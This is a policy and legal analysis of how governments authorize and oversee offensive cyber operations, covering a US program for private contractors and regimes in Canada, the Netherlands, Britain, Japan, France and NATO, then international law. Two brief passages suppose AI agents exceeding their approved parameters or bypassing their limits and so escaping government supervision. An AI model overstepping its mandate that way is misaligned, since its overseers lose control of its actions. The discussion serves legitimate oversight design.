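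During an operation, companies must also immediately notify the National Coordination Center, the interagency body that manages the program, if they develop a reasonable belief that an approved operation "may result in" a Critical Outcome. This lower bar is sensible because the people inside the network are likely to see the danger first. But the clause doesn't require the company to pause while officials decide what to do, which seems a strange omission when someone may be about to die. The operating procedures could add that requirement in one sentence.

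### Discovering that an operation has gone too far

The memorandum requires a company to stop if it "discovers" activity beyond the approved parameters. Its examples are unintentionally targeting an American, a system in the United States, or a system that an American controls. The company must then carry out minimization, which in surveillance law means limiting the information it keeps and shares about Americans. It must also notify the National Coordination Center, which informs the Justice Department.

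The duty starts only when someone discovers the excess, which may be well after it occurs. If operators stray into an American system on Monday and nobody notices until a review of the logs on Friday, the company can carry on until then without breaching this clause, which doesn't require it to look any sooner. Other provisions may fill this gap, because the procedures must keep the center "fully apprised" of companies' operational activities and ensure the government's "complete oversight and control". Whether they fill it depends largely on whether an official watches the operation live or reads a report about it afterwards.

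Operators may also exceed the mandate without realizing it if they know where a server is but not who runs the data center. A gang's server with an address in Frankfurt may look German, but if an American cloud company owns the data center, the server is arguably under the control of a United States person, a term that includes most companies incorporated in the United States.

Devin Lynch, a former official in the Office of the National Cyber Director, focuses his criticism on this in an essay for Aspen Digital. The company has to notice the error, stop, clean up after itself and report, so approval at the start gives the government little control over what follows. Lynch also presents the defenders' reply that the companies are ordinary contractors, who propose operations and wait for the government to approve each one. Cooper and Chertoff likewise consider the program closer to defense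 contracting than to proposals that would let victims hack back on their own. This reply seems right about the choice of target, but it is weaker once the operation is under way, unless an official is watching closely enough to intervene.

The memorandum does not mention AI agents. Its instruction that the center use automation where appropriate refers to running the program, not to hacking. Lawyers have begun to warn companies about agents. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) advises that agents make an operation more likely to exceed its approved parameters, and that the resulting liability could build up "at machine speed". Cooper and Chertoff argue that an agent that bypasses its limits is by definition outside government supervision, and so may be outside any legal protection that comes with that supervision. An agent's commands are easy to log, so a company that checked the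 log as the agent worked could quickly discover that an operation had exceeded its parameters.

### The bond and who pays for mistakes

The White House authorized the two departments to require a company to put up a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract. Some summaries wrongly describe the bond as compulsory.

Lynch sees the bond as a sign that the program copies privateering. Governments once issued letters of marque, which licensed private shipowners to capture enemy vessels. In 1776 the Continental Congress required bonds of $5,000, or $10,000 for larger ships, to hold the owners to the rules. Lynch distinguishes a bond for policing the use of force from the bonds federal contractors often post, which guarantee that the government gets what it paid for. Lynch also objects that the Constitution gives Congress the power to grant letters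 of marque. A House bill to revive them for cyberspace has been in committee since August 2025.

The bond's incentives seem more important than the historical comparison. A million-dollar bond is small for a large defense contractor but serious for the small firms that the White House also hopes to attract. If straying outside the approved limits breaks the contract, a company that looks hard for its own mistakes and reports them risks losing the bond, while one that looks less hard may keep it. The departments could avoid this by taking the bond when a company fails to monitor or report, and treating promptly reported accidents more leniently.

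Legal liability may be a bigger risk to a company than the bond. American law forbids unauthorized access to computers but exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has squarely decided whether the exemption covers private firms working for those agencies. They also cite a recent Supreme Court decision involving Fluor, which held that contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize. Crowell & Moring find no protection against civil suits from bystanders whose systems an operation damages. Foreign courts may also disregard US authorization.

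Retaliation is another risk. Crowell & Moring recount that when the FBI disrupted a network of hijacked devices run by a Chinese group called Flax Typhoon, the hackers struck back with a flood of traffic and stopped only when they learned that their target was the FBI. They might not stop for a private company. Shah and Harding want Congress to give participants blanket legal protection for a first year and then reconsider. Bailey (2026) argues in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that without some such protection, large companies are unlikely to accept such poorly defined risks.

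### The missing procedures and the defense bill

Much of this depends on operating procedures that were due by October 11, 2026. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork, and that pay and protections for companies remained unresolved. No procedures appear to have become public since. They may exist in secret, because parts must follow the classified annex. The directors may not approve any operation that doesn't comply with the procedures, so under its own terms the program cannot begin hacking until the procedures are finished. The directors' first status report is due in early February 2027. Under the memorandum, it goes to two White House officials, not to Congress.

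Congress has been considering a separate role for contractors in military operations. Contractors may currently supply the tools, but uniformed personnel do the "hands-on-keyboard" work, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) reported its defense bill for fiscal year 2027 on June 15. *Senate FY27 NDAA Opens Door to Contractor Cyber Operations* (Isenberg, 2026) describes a pilot program in the bill for contractors to conduct "cyber access operations" under Cyber Command. The phrase suggests that contractors would break into systems and the military would do any damage, although access can be the hardest part of an operation to describe in advance.

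Congress had not settled the defense bill by early November, when industry groups were still urging lawmakers to use it to renew a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A stopgap keeps those protections in place only until December 11. The August program depends on shared threat information because participating companies may base their proposals on what other firms tell them.

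### Warrants that specify the command

American courts have approved remote operations with far more exact limits. Cooper and Chertoff note that law enforcement agencies have usually had a court's permission or worked with foreign partners when removing malware or taking down networks of hijacked computers.

In early 2021 hackers broke into many email servers that ran Microsoft Exchange and left behind web shells, small scripts that let an intruder control a server through a web browser. Some owners failed to remove them. That April the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used a warrant from a federal court in Texas to delete one group's remaining web shells from hundreds of computers in the United States. Agents copied each web shell, then sent a command through it that made the server delete only that file, identified by its unique path. They did not patch the servers or search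 for other malware.

The second clean-up removed PlugX, malware that Chinese hackers used to steal files. The French security company Sekoia had taken over an internet address that infected computers contacted for instructions, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it didn't affect the computers' legitimate functions. The Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the FBI had then removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States under nine warrants, the first from August 2024.

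The Constitution requires a warrant to describe specifically what the authorities will search or seize. Investigators could meet that standard because the hackers had already broken in, which is the unpredictable part. They had left a known program on each machine, with a channel that accepted commands, so the FBI did not need to find a way in. It wanted only to delete the program, and it could test the deletion beforehand on a copy. The number of machines made little difference, since a command that safely removes one copy of PlugX will probably remove thousands of others. The single ransomware server in the earlier example is a harder case, because nobody knows yet how to get in or what else the machine does.

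Some of the August program's work could resemble the clean-ups. Shah and Harding suggest starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. Officials could name each wallet in the package. But to break into a gang's private network, the company would have to find its own way in after the directors had signed.

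## How do other states set the limits, and what have their reviewers found?

In Canada and the Netherlands, independent reviewers have read their governments' secret approvals for hacking and published criticisms. Officials in both countries have to approve operations before anyone knows every machine involved. Canada relies on broad approvals that last a year. The Netherlands lets its intelligence services add machines during some operations and gives a supervisor the power to stop them.

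### Canada's two ministers

The Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) gave the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, its own power to disrupt foreign networks. Its defensive operations help protect federal systems and other systems the government designates as important. Its active operations interfere with foreign people, groups or states in matters of international affairs, defense or security. The defense minister authorizes both kinds, but needs the foreign minister's consent for active operations and only has to consult the foreign minister about defensive ones. CSE calls this a "two-key" system in its *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), although the foreign minister can't block a defensive operation.

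Before signing an authorization, Canada's defense minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that the activities are proportionate and that nothing else could reasonably achieve the objective. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) may not cause death or bodily harm, intentionally or through criminal negligence, or willfully try to obstruct justice or democracy. It also may not direct an operation at Canadians, at anyone in Canada or at network infrastructure in Canada. An operator can apply most of these limits before knowing the route to the target. It is less clear how the limit on infrastructure applies to a rented server in Montreal that operators only pass through on the way to a target abroad.

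The list of what a minister may permit is much looser. It includes gaining access to part of the global network, and installing, modifying, disrupting or deleting anything on it. It also includes "any other activity that is reasonable in the circumstances" and reasonably necessary to support the rest. A minister who copied this list into an authorization would approve every step of a typical intrusion without naming any machine.

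CSE needs very few authorizations because each is valid for a year and can support several operations. In 2025–26 it had three for active operations and one for defensive operations. Malone and Rudolph (2025), in *How Often Is CSE Receiving Ministerial Authorization to Launch Otherwise Prohibited Cyber Attacks*, counted one active authorization in 2019 and three in 2023. These figures are a poor measure of how often CSE hacks anyone, and the government had never published the text of an authorization.

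One recent operation closely resembles the invented ransomware case. CSE says it worked with allies and police to disable a ransomware group's infrastructure and delete a large amount of stolen data that was for sale. The group was responsible for more than 25 incidents in Canada, including in health care and transportation. CSE does not describe how it gained access or whose machines it went through.

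### What the Canadian reviewers found

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) report *Communications Security Establishment’s Governance of Active and Defensive Cyber Operations* examines the first authorizations and covers the period up to August 2020. Its findings became public only in April 2024, and paNOW reported them in *Spy watchdog warns of ‘significant legal risks’ if cyberops breach international law* (2024).

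NSIRA found that the authorizations described the approved activities in very general terms. One class included interfering with "elements of the global information infrastructure", which could describe nearly anything a person does in cyberspace. The authorizations typically identified the target only as a "foreign actor". Yet the foreign minister had cited the "carefully defined" classes of activity as a reassurance when responding to CSE's request.

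CSE had been more precise in its written applications, where it gave examples of the techniques it might use. But it did not present the examples as a complete list, and only the authorization has legal force, so the examples that helped persuade the minister did not limit what CSE could do. This seems the most important finding, because adding detail to the application alone would not have fixed the problem.

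CSE defended the ministers' broad approvals by saying that internal controls narrow them for each operation. Groups of directors or more senior officials approve CSE's plans for individual operations. However, NSIRA found that the last document before an operation sometimes contained important information missing from the earlier plans, even though a lower level of management approved it.

NSIRA recommended that both the applications and the authorizations describe activities, techniques and target sets more precisely. In its published response, CSE agreed but maintained that the minister had always received enough information. It promised to move more of what it told ministers in briefings into the written documents where this was "operationally appropriate". That would improve the authorizations, because a minister can't hold an agency to a limit that appears only in a briefing.

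The government rejected two other recommendations. NSIRA worried that CSE might classify an early strike against a threat as defensive and so avoid needing the foreign minister's consent, and it wanted a clear threshold between active operations and "pre-emptive" defensive ones. CSE and Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, replied that the law does not provide for pre-emptive defensive operations. A defensive operation requires a credible threat to a designated system, though the system need not have been compromised yet. This reply answers NSIRA's use of the term "pre-emptive" but does less to address its concern, because someone still has to decide when a threat is credible enough. CSE also refused to include all relevant targeting information in every plan and in everything it gives Global Affairs, saying that the ministry was satisfied with what it received.

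They did agree to tell each other about new developments that affect an operation's risk, including while it is under way. This may matter more than adding detail to the authorization, because operators learn a great deal after they get into the target system. The arrangement depends on operators recognizing when a discovery is relevant to diplomats.

NSIRA's *Review of Communications Security Establishment (CSE)’s Active and Defensive Cyber Operations* (2025) examined the operations themselves and included four detailed case studies. It found the operations it reviewed lawful, which is somewhat reassuring, but an agency can comply with a broad authorization fairly easily. It also found that applications still lacked information the minister needed, such as a clear explanation of how an operation could lead to the collection of intelligence under a separate authorization.

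This time NSIRA asked CSE to stop submitting generic applications and apply for each operation individually. CSE and Global Affairs refused. They said the authorizations addressed "well-defined threats" and were not really generic, but had to cover cases in which CSE did not know the actor's identity, location or context when it applied. They had also added detail to the applications in 2021 and 2022. Global Affairs receives a mission plan for each operation and assesses its diplomatic risks and compliance with international law.

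There is a good argument for this arrangement. A ministerial application for every operation could take so long that the target moves, and a minister who signs dozens may not read any of them closely. But the arrangement makes Global Affairs the main outside check on individual CSE operations. CSE and Global Affairs also rejected NSIRA's advice that the ministry gain the ability to assess risky techniques independently, replying that Global Affairs relies on CSE for technology just as CSE relies on Global Affairs for foreign policy. If CSE underestimates how far a tool might spread, the diplomats reviewing its plan are unlikely to notice.

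Canada controls intelligence gathering more strictly than cyber operations. An independent Intelligence Commissioner must approve intelligence authorizations before they take effect, but has no such role in cyber operations. In one annual report, the commissioner described refusing one authorization and only partly approving others because the activities were too broad. The agencies then submitted narrower requests with fuller reasons, which the commissioner approved. Malone and Rudolph found that the commissioner gave only partial approval to all three of CSE's foreign intelligence authorizations in 2023, and criticized CSE's reliance on a catch-all provision in the act. The act contains a similar provision for cyber operations.

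CJME reported that by 2025 the commissioner was fully approving 13 of 14 authorizations from CSE and Canada's domestic security service. The agencies may have learned to write narrower requests, or the commissioner may have become easier to satisfy. Either way, the earlier refusals show that the agencies could be more precise when someone had the power to send a request back. Oddly, Canadian law requires an independent commissioner to approve an authorization to copy the files on a foreign server, but not one to delete them.

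After an authorization expires, CSE has 90 days to report the outcome to the defense minister, who passes the report to NSIRA. NSIRA can also examine the files itself. In January, NSIRA (2026) told the minister that it was starting a review of CSE's targeting activities, including their compliance with ministerial authorizations.

### Dutch rules for targets that move

Dutch law gives an independent body a veto before hacking begins. Under the main intelligence law of 2017, a minister permits the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) or its military counterpart (MIVD) to enter a device. A review board, the TIB, then decides whether the permission is lawful. The government told the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, that the TIB's decision is binding and that a separate body, the CTIVD, supervises the services.

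Foreign hackers who kept changing servers made this system hard to use. In the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2022), the explanatory memorandum for a new law, ministers described attackers who might switch from a server in the Netherlands to one in South America within moments, using each machine for only a small part of the attack. The ministers concluded that the services could not describe their route in detail beforehand. They also accepted that some of the machines would belong to third parties and have many other users, and that the services could not avoid invading those users' privacy.

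Parliament responded with a temporary law, the *Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD naar landen met een offensief cyberprogramma* (Staatsblad, 2024), which took effect in July 2024. Its hacking rules cover investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs aimed at the Netherlands or its interests. These rules govern intelligence collection rather than sabotage, so they are only partly comparable to rules for operations meant to cause damage.

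Under the temporary law, permission to hack one machine also covers another machine that the same person or organization uses, if it replaces or supplements the original. The service must notify the CTIVD immediately, and the original permission's end date still applies. If a Russian hacking group switches from one rented server to another, for example, the service can hack the new server without a new request.

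However, this rule does not seem to cover every machine on the way to the new server. If the service could reach that server through the hosting company's administration console, it would need some other legal basis to enter the console, because the group doesn't use the console as a replacement for its server. Operators also have to establish who is using the replacement server, since they could follow the wrong customer if two groups rent similar machines or share tools.

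Under the law's temporary rules, a request to enter a machine also no longer has to describe the technical risks, but the CTIVD can examine them during the operation. A service's own head can approve preliminary scanning of systems, again with immediate notice to the CTIVD. The ministers reasoned that the form of control should match the stage of the operation, since there is little use in the TIB assessing the risks of a machine that nobody has found yet.

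If the CTIVD thinks one of these powers is being misused, it gives the minister a provisional finding and three days to respond. In its final ruling, which is binding, the CTIVD can order the service to stop using the power and delete the data. The minister normally has another three days to carry out the ruling. An appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, doesn't suspend the ruling, although the minister can seek urgent relief.

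The timetable is quick for a government but slow compared with an intrusion. It suits espionage fairly well because much of the harm comes from keeping and using the information, and a service can delete what it has collected. Stopping an operation after it has erased a hospital's records would do much less good. For destructive operations, a supervisor would need to be able to intervene before a risky step, which comes close to requiring approval for that step.

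There is little evidence yet on how well the Dutch arrangement works. In an early evaluation, AIVD and MIVD's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), ministers reported that problems with the CTIVD's accommodation had prevented it from supervising fully. The TIB would not assess requests under the new arrangements unless the CTIVD could do its part. The CTIVD was not ready until October 2025, and one issue with bulk data remained even then. Before that, the services had submitted only three pilot requests that used the provisions for adding machines and other identifiers.

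The CTIVD had issued no binding finding of unlawfulness, but there were so few cases that this is almost no evidence of whether the safeguard works. Ministers reported that adding identifiers had made operations more effective, but they based this on interviews within the two services. The TIB (2025) reviewed requests to renew hacking operations under the act and could not see the significant extra results the services had hoped for, though it thought it was too early for a full judgment. In questions published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, members of the D66 party asked what the ministers' optimism was based on.

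The act has also made prior review more laborious. Because the minister can now appeal, the TIB writes longer rulings that address every relevant legal point. A few cases took more than four weeks, and ministers want a legal deadline. The TIB and CTIVD would prefer a single overseer in the permanent law, because their work on the same operations increasingly overlaps. This seems sensible, because whoever approved the original target is well placed to judge whether the next machine belongs to that target. The temporary law lapses four years after it took effect, and members of parliament were still discussing the wider revision in June 2026, according to Tweede Kamer's *Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD* (2026).

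### Britain, Japan and France

Britain's National Cyber Force, a partnership between the military and intelligence agencies, published principles in 2023 saying that its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountability includes legal and ministerial control, precision concerns timing and targeting, and calibration means assessing an operation's impact, including the risk of escalation. These standards are sensible for planners, but "calibrated" is too general to help an operator decide whether to enter an unexpected server.

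The legal approvals can be broad too. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister can authorize acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful in Britain. An authorization may name a particular act, describe a type of act, or cover what officers do during a specified operation. It normally lasts six months. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary, that their likely consequences are reasonable, and that arrangements exist to keep officers from going further than necessary.

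In Britain, warrants issued under a 2016 law to hack devices for information need approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner. The 1994 authorizations need only the minister's approval, though the Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees their use afterwards. Britain, rather like Canada, therefore has a stronger independent check before some intelligence collection than before some operations meant to disrupt. British inspectors do not seem to have published anything as detailed as NSIRA's criticism of how authorizations describe cyber operations. The National Cyber Force funds the research network behind RUSI's *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026). This work should help public debate, but it can't replace an inspector's review of the files.

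Japan's 2025 active cyber defense legislation lets specially designated police officers enter and neutralize servers used for attacks. In more serious cases, the prime minister can order the armed forces to do so. Both normally need prior approval from a new independent commission, but if there is no time to ask, they can act first and notify the commission afterwards. Operations against servers abroad also require consultation with the foreign minister.

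The emergency exception is hard to avoid because an attack may do its damage within minutes, but the exception could become the normal route if officials treat every attack as an emergency. The system is still too new for the public to judge how often officials will use the exception or how demanding the commission will be. It would help to know how many operations the commission approved beforehand and how many it learned about afterwards.

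France has published a military doctrine but much less about individual approvals. The public version, from 2019, places offensive cyber operations under the authority of the president and the chief of the defense staff, and makes the cyber commander responsible for planning and coordinating them. It treats these operations as a normal military capability that needs close control because of its political, legal and military risks. A separate law lets state agencies enter systems involved in an attack to understand it and neutralize its effects, under conditions set by the prime minister. An outsider can't learn from the doctrine or the law how closely a French order describes the machines its operators may use.

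### Effects that allies lend to NATO

NATO relies on its members for offensive cyber operations. Under an arrangement called "sovereign cyber effects provided voluntarily by allies", a NATO commander can ask for an effect, such as disrupting an opponent's communications during an operation. A member state decides whether to provide it and keeps control of its own operators and tools. It can also keep its access secret, even from other members, which makes it more willing to help.

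This divides knowledge of the operation between the commander, who knows why the effect matters and when it should happen, and the ally, who knows the route and what else is on the network. If the ally's operators discover that the opponent's communications server also handles emergency calls, they have to stop or tell the commander enough to reconsider the request. The national mandate and the NATO mission both have to permit the operation, but neither ensures that everyone has the information needed to judge it.

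### How the systems compare

The table leaves out the United States, and its Dutch entry covers only intelligence operations under the temporary law.

| System | Who approves | How specific the approval is | When the operation changes course | Who checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Defense minister, with the foreign minister's consent for active operations | Objectives and classes of activity for a year, with plans for individual operations | CSE and Global Affairs share new risk information; CSE needs a new authorization for activities outside the existing ones | NSIRA |
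| Netherlands | Minister, then the TIB | Permission concerning a person's or organization's machines | The service can add a replacement or additional machine and must notify the CTIVD | CTIVD, which can also intervene during the operation |
| United Kingdom | Minister under the 1994 act | A particular act, a type of act or a specified operation | Officers can continue within the authorization's terms | Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
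| Japan | Independent commission, except in emergencies | Measures against servers used in attacks | Officials can act without prior approval if there is no time, then notify the commission | The commission |
| France | President and military chain of command | Not public for individual orders | Not public | No detailed public review of these orders |
| NATO | The alliance approves the mission; the contributing ally approves its own operation | The requested effect, with national control over how to produce it | The ally can stop or refuse | The ally's own reviewers |

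None of the published rules requires a complete access path before an operation begins. The Dutch law deals most directly with operators finding another machine, because it defines which machines they may add and requires them to give notice at once. Canada's promise to share new risk information covers more kinds of unexpected events but leaves more to the operators' judgment. For an operation that could damage a shared server, a better rule might require both immediate notice, as the Dutch law does, and a pause until someone has checked who else depends on the server.

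Such a pause would delay the operation, and a target might disappear while the reviewer was off duty. Governments could keep the pause short by having someone on duty who knows the operation and has the authority to decide. An AI agent that finds new machines every few minutes could easily send that person notices faster than they could investigate them, so it would have to wait for an answer or work only on machines already within its mandate.

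## What does international law permit, according to the Tallinn Manual and states?

Officials in several countries have to consider international law before they approve an operation. Canada's foreign ministry checks CSE's mission plans against it, and the American program for private companies excludes anything likely to amount to a use of force. No treaty sets out how states may hack one another, so lawyers have to apply older rules that governments developed with soldiers, ships and missiles in mind. Governments agree fairly well on how these rules apply to a hack that crashes an aircraft, but much less on how they apply to the quiet intrusions that their own agencies routinely carry out.

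The usual starting point is the *Tallinn Manual*. The CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center in Tallinn, Estonia, brought together independent experts to write it under the American law professor Michael Schmitt. The first edition, from 2013, contains 95 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace*, and deals mainly with force and war. Nineteen experts wrote the second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which has 154 rules and also covers everyday peacetime hacking. The commentary under each rule, which is often more useful than the rule itself, records where the experts disagreed.

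The Manual represents only its authors' views and is not a treaty. Paul Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, called such projects useful in a speech to military lawyers, *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, but pointed out that only states can make international law. The University of Reading announced that Schmitt has agreed to direct a third edition. It does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so the rule numbers here are from the 2017 edition.

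States have begun to publish their own interpretations of international law. A survey of NATO's members, described in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, found that 17 of the 32 had issued national positions by early 2026. Another ten had only joined a European Union declaration, and five had published nothing. Where these statements differ from the Manual, a careful adviser gives them more weight, because they come from the governments that make the law and may retaliate if they think someone has broken it.

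### Four tests in peacetime

A legal adviser can consider possible breaches in order, from the mildest to the gravest. Ney's lawyers begin by asking where the target is, what people use it for, how the operators will get in, what the operation will do to the system, and which civilians or public services depend on it. They can often answer the first two questions from good intelligence. The means of entry may not be known yet, and the last two questions require prediction.

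The mildest breach is a violation of sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. The Manual's experts concluded under Rule 4 that an operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or a loss of function in another country, or if it interferes with something only a government does, such as collecting taxes. They could not agree about operations with smaller effects. Under Rule 32, they concluded that spying is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state does it may be.

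Rule 66 covers prohibited intervention. In a 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that an intervention is unlawful if it coerces a state over matters the state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Governments have given many examples of cyber operations that would be unlawful on this basis. Richard Visek (2024), then the State Department's acting legal adviser, cited two of Canada's examples in his lecture *International Law and Cyberspace*: disabling an election commission just before a vote, and disrupting a major gas pipeline to make a government change its position in energy negotiations.

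The pipeline example is a clear case of coercion because the hackers want something specific. If a state shuts down another country's hospital computers and demands nothing, it is less clear that it has coerced anyone. The Netherlands describes coercion as compelling a state to do something it would not otherwise do. Suella Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, argued for a broader reading in her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*. Under that reading, depriving a state of control can be coercion even if nobody can identify a decision it was forced to make. Her examples included hospital computers and the telephone systems that dispatch ambulances. Slovenia uses both readings in one paragraph of its 2026 position, which suggests the question is still open.

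Germany also requires that the hacking state intend to intervene, while the African Union considers even an unsuccessful attempt unlawful. An operator can't determine any of this by examining the network, so the people who ordered the operation have to explain its purpose.

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would qualify. The Manual's commentary lists eight factors that governments are likely to consider:

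- how severe the harm is
- how soon it appears
- how directly it follows from the operation
- how far the operation intrudes into protected systems
- how easily anyone can measure the effects
- whether the operation is military in character
- how closely a state is involved
- whether international law generally presumes that kind of act lawful, as it does propaganda

Severity matters most, and any operation that injures people or destroys property will probably qualify. Below that level, the factors on the list are unweighted, so two competent lawyers could apply them to the same blackout and disagree. A state planning an operation knows whether the operation is military and who is behind it, but has to predict the first three factors.

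According to Ney, Pentagon lawyers ask whether an operation causes injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or mine had caused it. The French defense ministry went further in its 2019 statement (CCDCOE, *National position of France (2019)*), saying that breaking into military systems to weaken French defenses could be a use of force even without physical effects. Code planted for later use might therefore count as force under the French test but not the American one. Ney warned that the targeted state may see an operation differently, which seems especially likely in such a case.

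The last test is whether an operation amounts to an armed attack, which gives the victim a right to use force in self-defense. Most states reserve this term for the gravest uses of force. France says an armed attack would involve substantial loss of life or considerable physical or economic damage, and that a series of smaller operations could together reach that level. In 2019 France said that no state had described a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack. The United States does not separate armed attacks from other uses of force, so under its view both it and its opponents have a right to self-defense against less serious operations.

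### When a breach can be justified

An operation that would otherwise break one of these rules may still be lawful. The simplest justification is consent, which allows American teams to search a partner's networks at its invitation. Consent covers only what the host agreed to, so a team that follows an intruder into a neighboring country's networks needs another legal basis.

Under Rules 20 to 25, a state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make another state stop breaking the law. They must be proportionate to the injury, and states generally agree that they may not involve force. Slovenia adds that they should be reversible as far as possible. The victim traditionally had to give notice first, but France, Britain and Slovenia accept exceptions. The UK Government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) argues that notice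 could expose the secret access on which the response depends.

The harder condition is that another state must have broken the law first. Ney said that the Pentagon often can't establish in time whether a hostile act was unlawful or which state was responsible, and that countermeasures are then unavailable. States also disagree about whether one state may take countermeasures on behalf of another. France rules this out, whereas Braverman invited states to consider how the law could allow for collective responses.

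The White House presumes that foreign gangs are independent of any state. This makes an operation against them easier to approve domestically, but harder to justify internationally as a countermeasure, because an independent gang's crimes are not a breach by a state. A lawyer could argue instead that the gang's host country broke its own duty not to knowingly let people use its territory for such acts. ComplexDiscovery reports that most NATO members consider this duty binding, but the United States holds that it is not yet a legal obligation in cyberspace, so American lawyers would have to depart from their government's position to use the argument.

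Rule 26, on necessity, lets a state act even when there is no wrongdoer. The action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Slovenia mentions protecting the electricity grid, food and water supplies, rail traffic and public health. A state might meet this standard if a gang were about to shut down its hospitals, but almost certainly not if the gang were stealing credit card numbers.

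Rules 71 to 75 cover self-defense, which may involve cyber operations or conventional weapons. Self-defense must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the UN Security Council. Most of the Manual's experts think a victim state may sometimes act against a state that is unwilling or unable to stop a large cyberattack by private hackers on its territory. France rejects this view.

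### Is breaking in enough?

Suppose an operator logs in to a foreign server, looks around and leaves without changing anything. Nobody has been coerced or hurt, so the only peacetime rule this could break is sovereignty. Whether it does depends on whom one asks:

| State or group | Position on entry without significant harm |
|---|---|
| France (2019) | A breach of sovereignty |
| United Kingdom (2021) | Not unlawful unless it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on intervention |
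| Germany (2021) | Not a breach if the effects stay below a certain level |
| African Union (2024) | Unlawful, with no minimum level of harm |
| United States (2020 and 2024) | No general prohibition, according to the Pentagon; the State Department is still studying the limits |
| New Zealand (2025) | Not every intrusion is a breach |
| Slovenia (2026) | Depends on the case, but may be a breach if it affects data or services essential to government |

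The United Kingdom considers sovereignty a principle behind other rules, so in its view a state can break the rule on intervention but not sovereignty itself. France treats sovereignty as a rule in its own right, as did the Manual's experts unanimously. *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2019) explains that the French definition of a cyberattack covers any breach of a system's confidentiality, so merely penetrating a system counts as one. Visek notes, however, that a 2022 French military manual may take a more nuanced view.

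Most states that have stated a position fall somewhere in between, treating sovereignty as a rule but requiring some level of harm for a violation. Canada looks at factors such as the scale and severity of disruption to essential services, the economy and government functions. This approach is reasonable for judging an incident afterwards but hard to turn into an instruction for an operator, who would need to know how much disruption is too much.

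Ney argued that no general ban existed on unauthorized operations below the level of intervention or force, because too few states had acted out of a sense of legal obligation. He pointed to the many states that had stayed silent about publicly known intrusions, and compared some military operations to ordinary espionage. The silence is weak evidence, because a victim may want to hide what it detected or may do the same thing to others. Fewer states are also silent now that the African Union's 55 members have adopted their common position. But Ney concluded only that states had not agreed that all such intrusions are unlawful, and this still looks right.

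The American doctrine of persistent engagement depends heavily on this argument. Countermeasures are a poor legal basis for a continuous campaign because they are temporary responses to particular wrongs. If entering a foreign network without doing much harm requires no justification, the campaign can continue without anyone having to prove which state committed a particular wrong.

The most recent statements have not settled the matter. Supporters of the American doctrine could cite New Zealand's 2025 position. Under that position, as quoted in CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, sovereignty does not prohibit necessary defensive measures against malicious hackers if the measures have "minimally destructive effects." Thailand's position from the same year seems stricter. Thailand holds that sovereignty applies in full and that an operation can be wrongful without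 being a use of force. CADE reports that South Korea described its own view as close to Thailand's.

### Passing through other countries' servers

The dispute matters a great deal when an operation uses third-party infrastructure. For example, American operators might break into a hosting company's machine in France to reach and disable a server in Russia. Britain's view is that they need no justification for the break-in if it does no serious harm in France, while France's view is that it violates French sovereignty.

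A countermeasure against Russia would not solve this problem, because it excuses only what is done to the responsible state. Russia's earlier misconduct may justify disabling the Russian server, but France has done nothing wrong. The operators would need French consent or a plea of necessity. The operation against TrickBot's infected computers could raise the same problem in every country that takes the French or African view.

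Sending data through a country's network differs from taking control of computers there. Visek doubts that even the African Union's strict rule covers the ordinary passage of data across the internet. France makes a similar distinction under the law of neutrality, which applies when states are at war. In its view, a warring state may route a cyberattack through a neutral country's systems if this has no effect on that country, but may not take control of the neutral country's computers to launch one.

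The distinction between logging in to a machine and merely sending data across it is one of the clearer legal lines, because operators usually know which they have done. They are less likely to know which country the machine is in, and even knowing that may not settle how the law applies. Visek asks how the law should treat an operation that affects one state's data on a cloud server in another, but leaves the question open.

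### What counts as an attack in war

In an armed conflict, the law of war also applies. It protects civilians partly through rules on "attacks," which are acts of violence against an adversary. These rules govern particular operations during a war, whoever started it. An attack in this sense differs from an "armed attack," which gives a state the right to defend itself. According to Ney, the Pentagon also applies the law's principles to cyber operations outside armed conflict, but as a matter of policy.

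Rule 92 defines a cyberattack as an operation that its planners could reasonably expect to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The harm can be indirect, so deleting a file is an attack if it foreseeably causes a train to crash.

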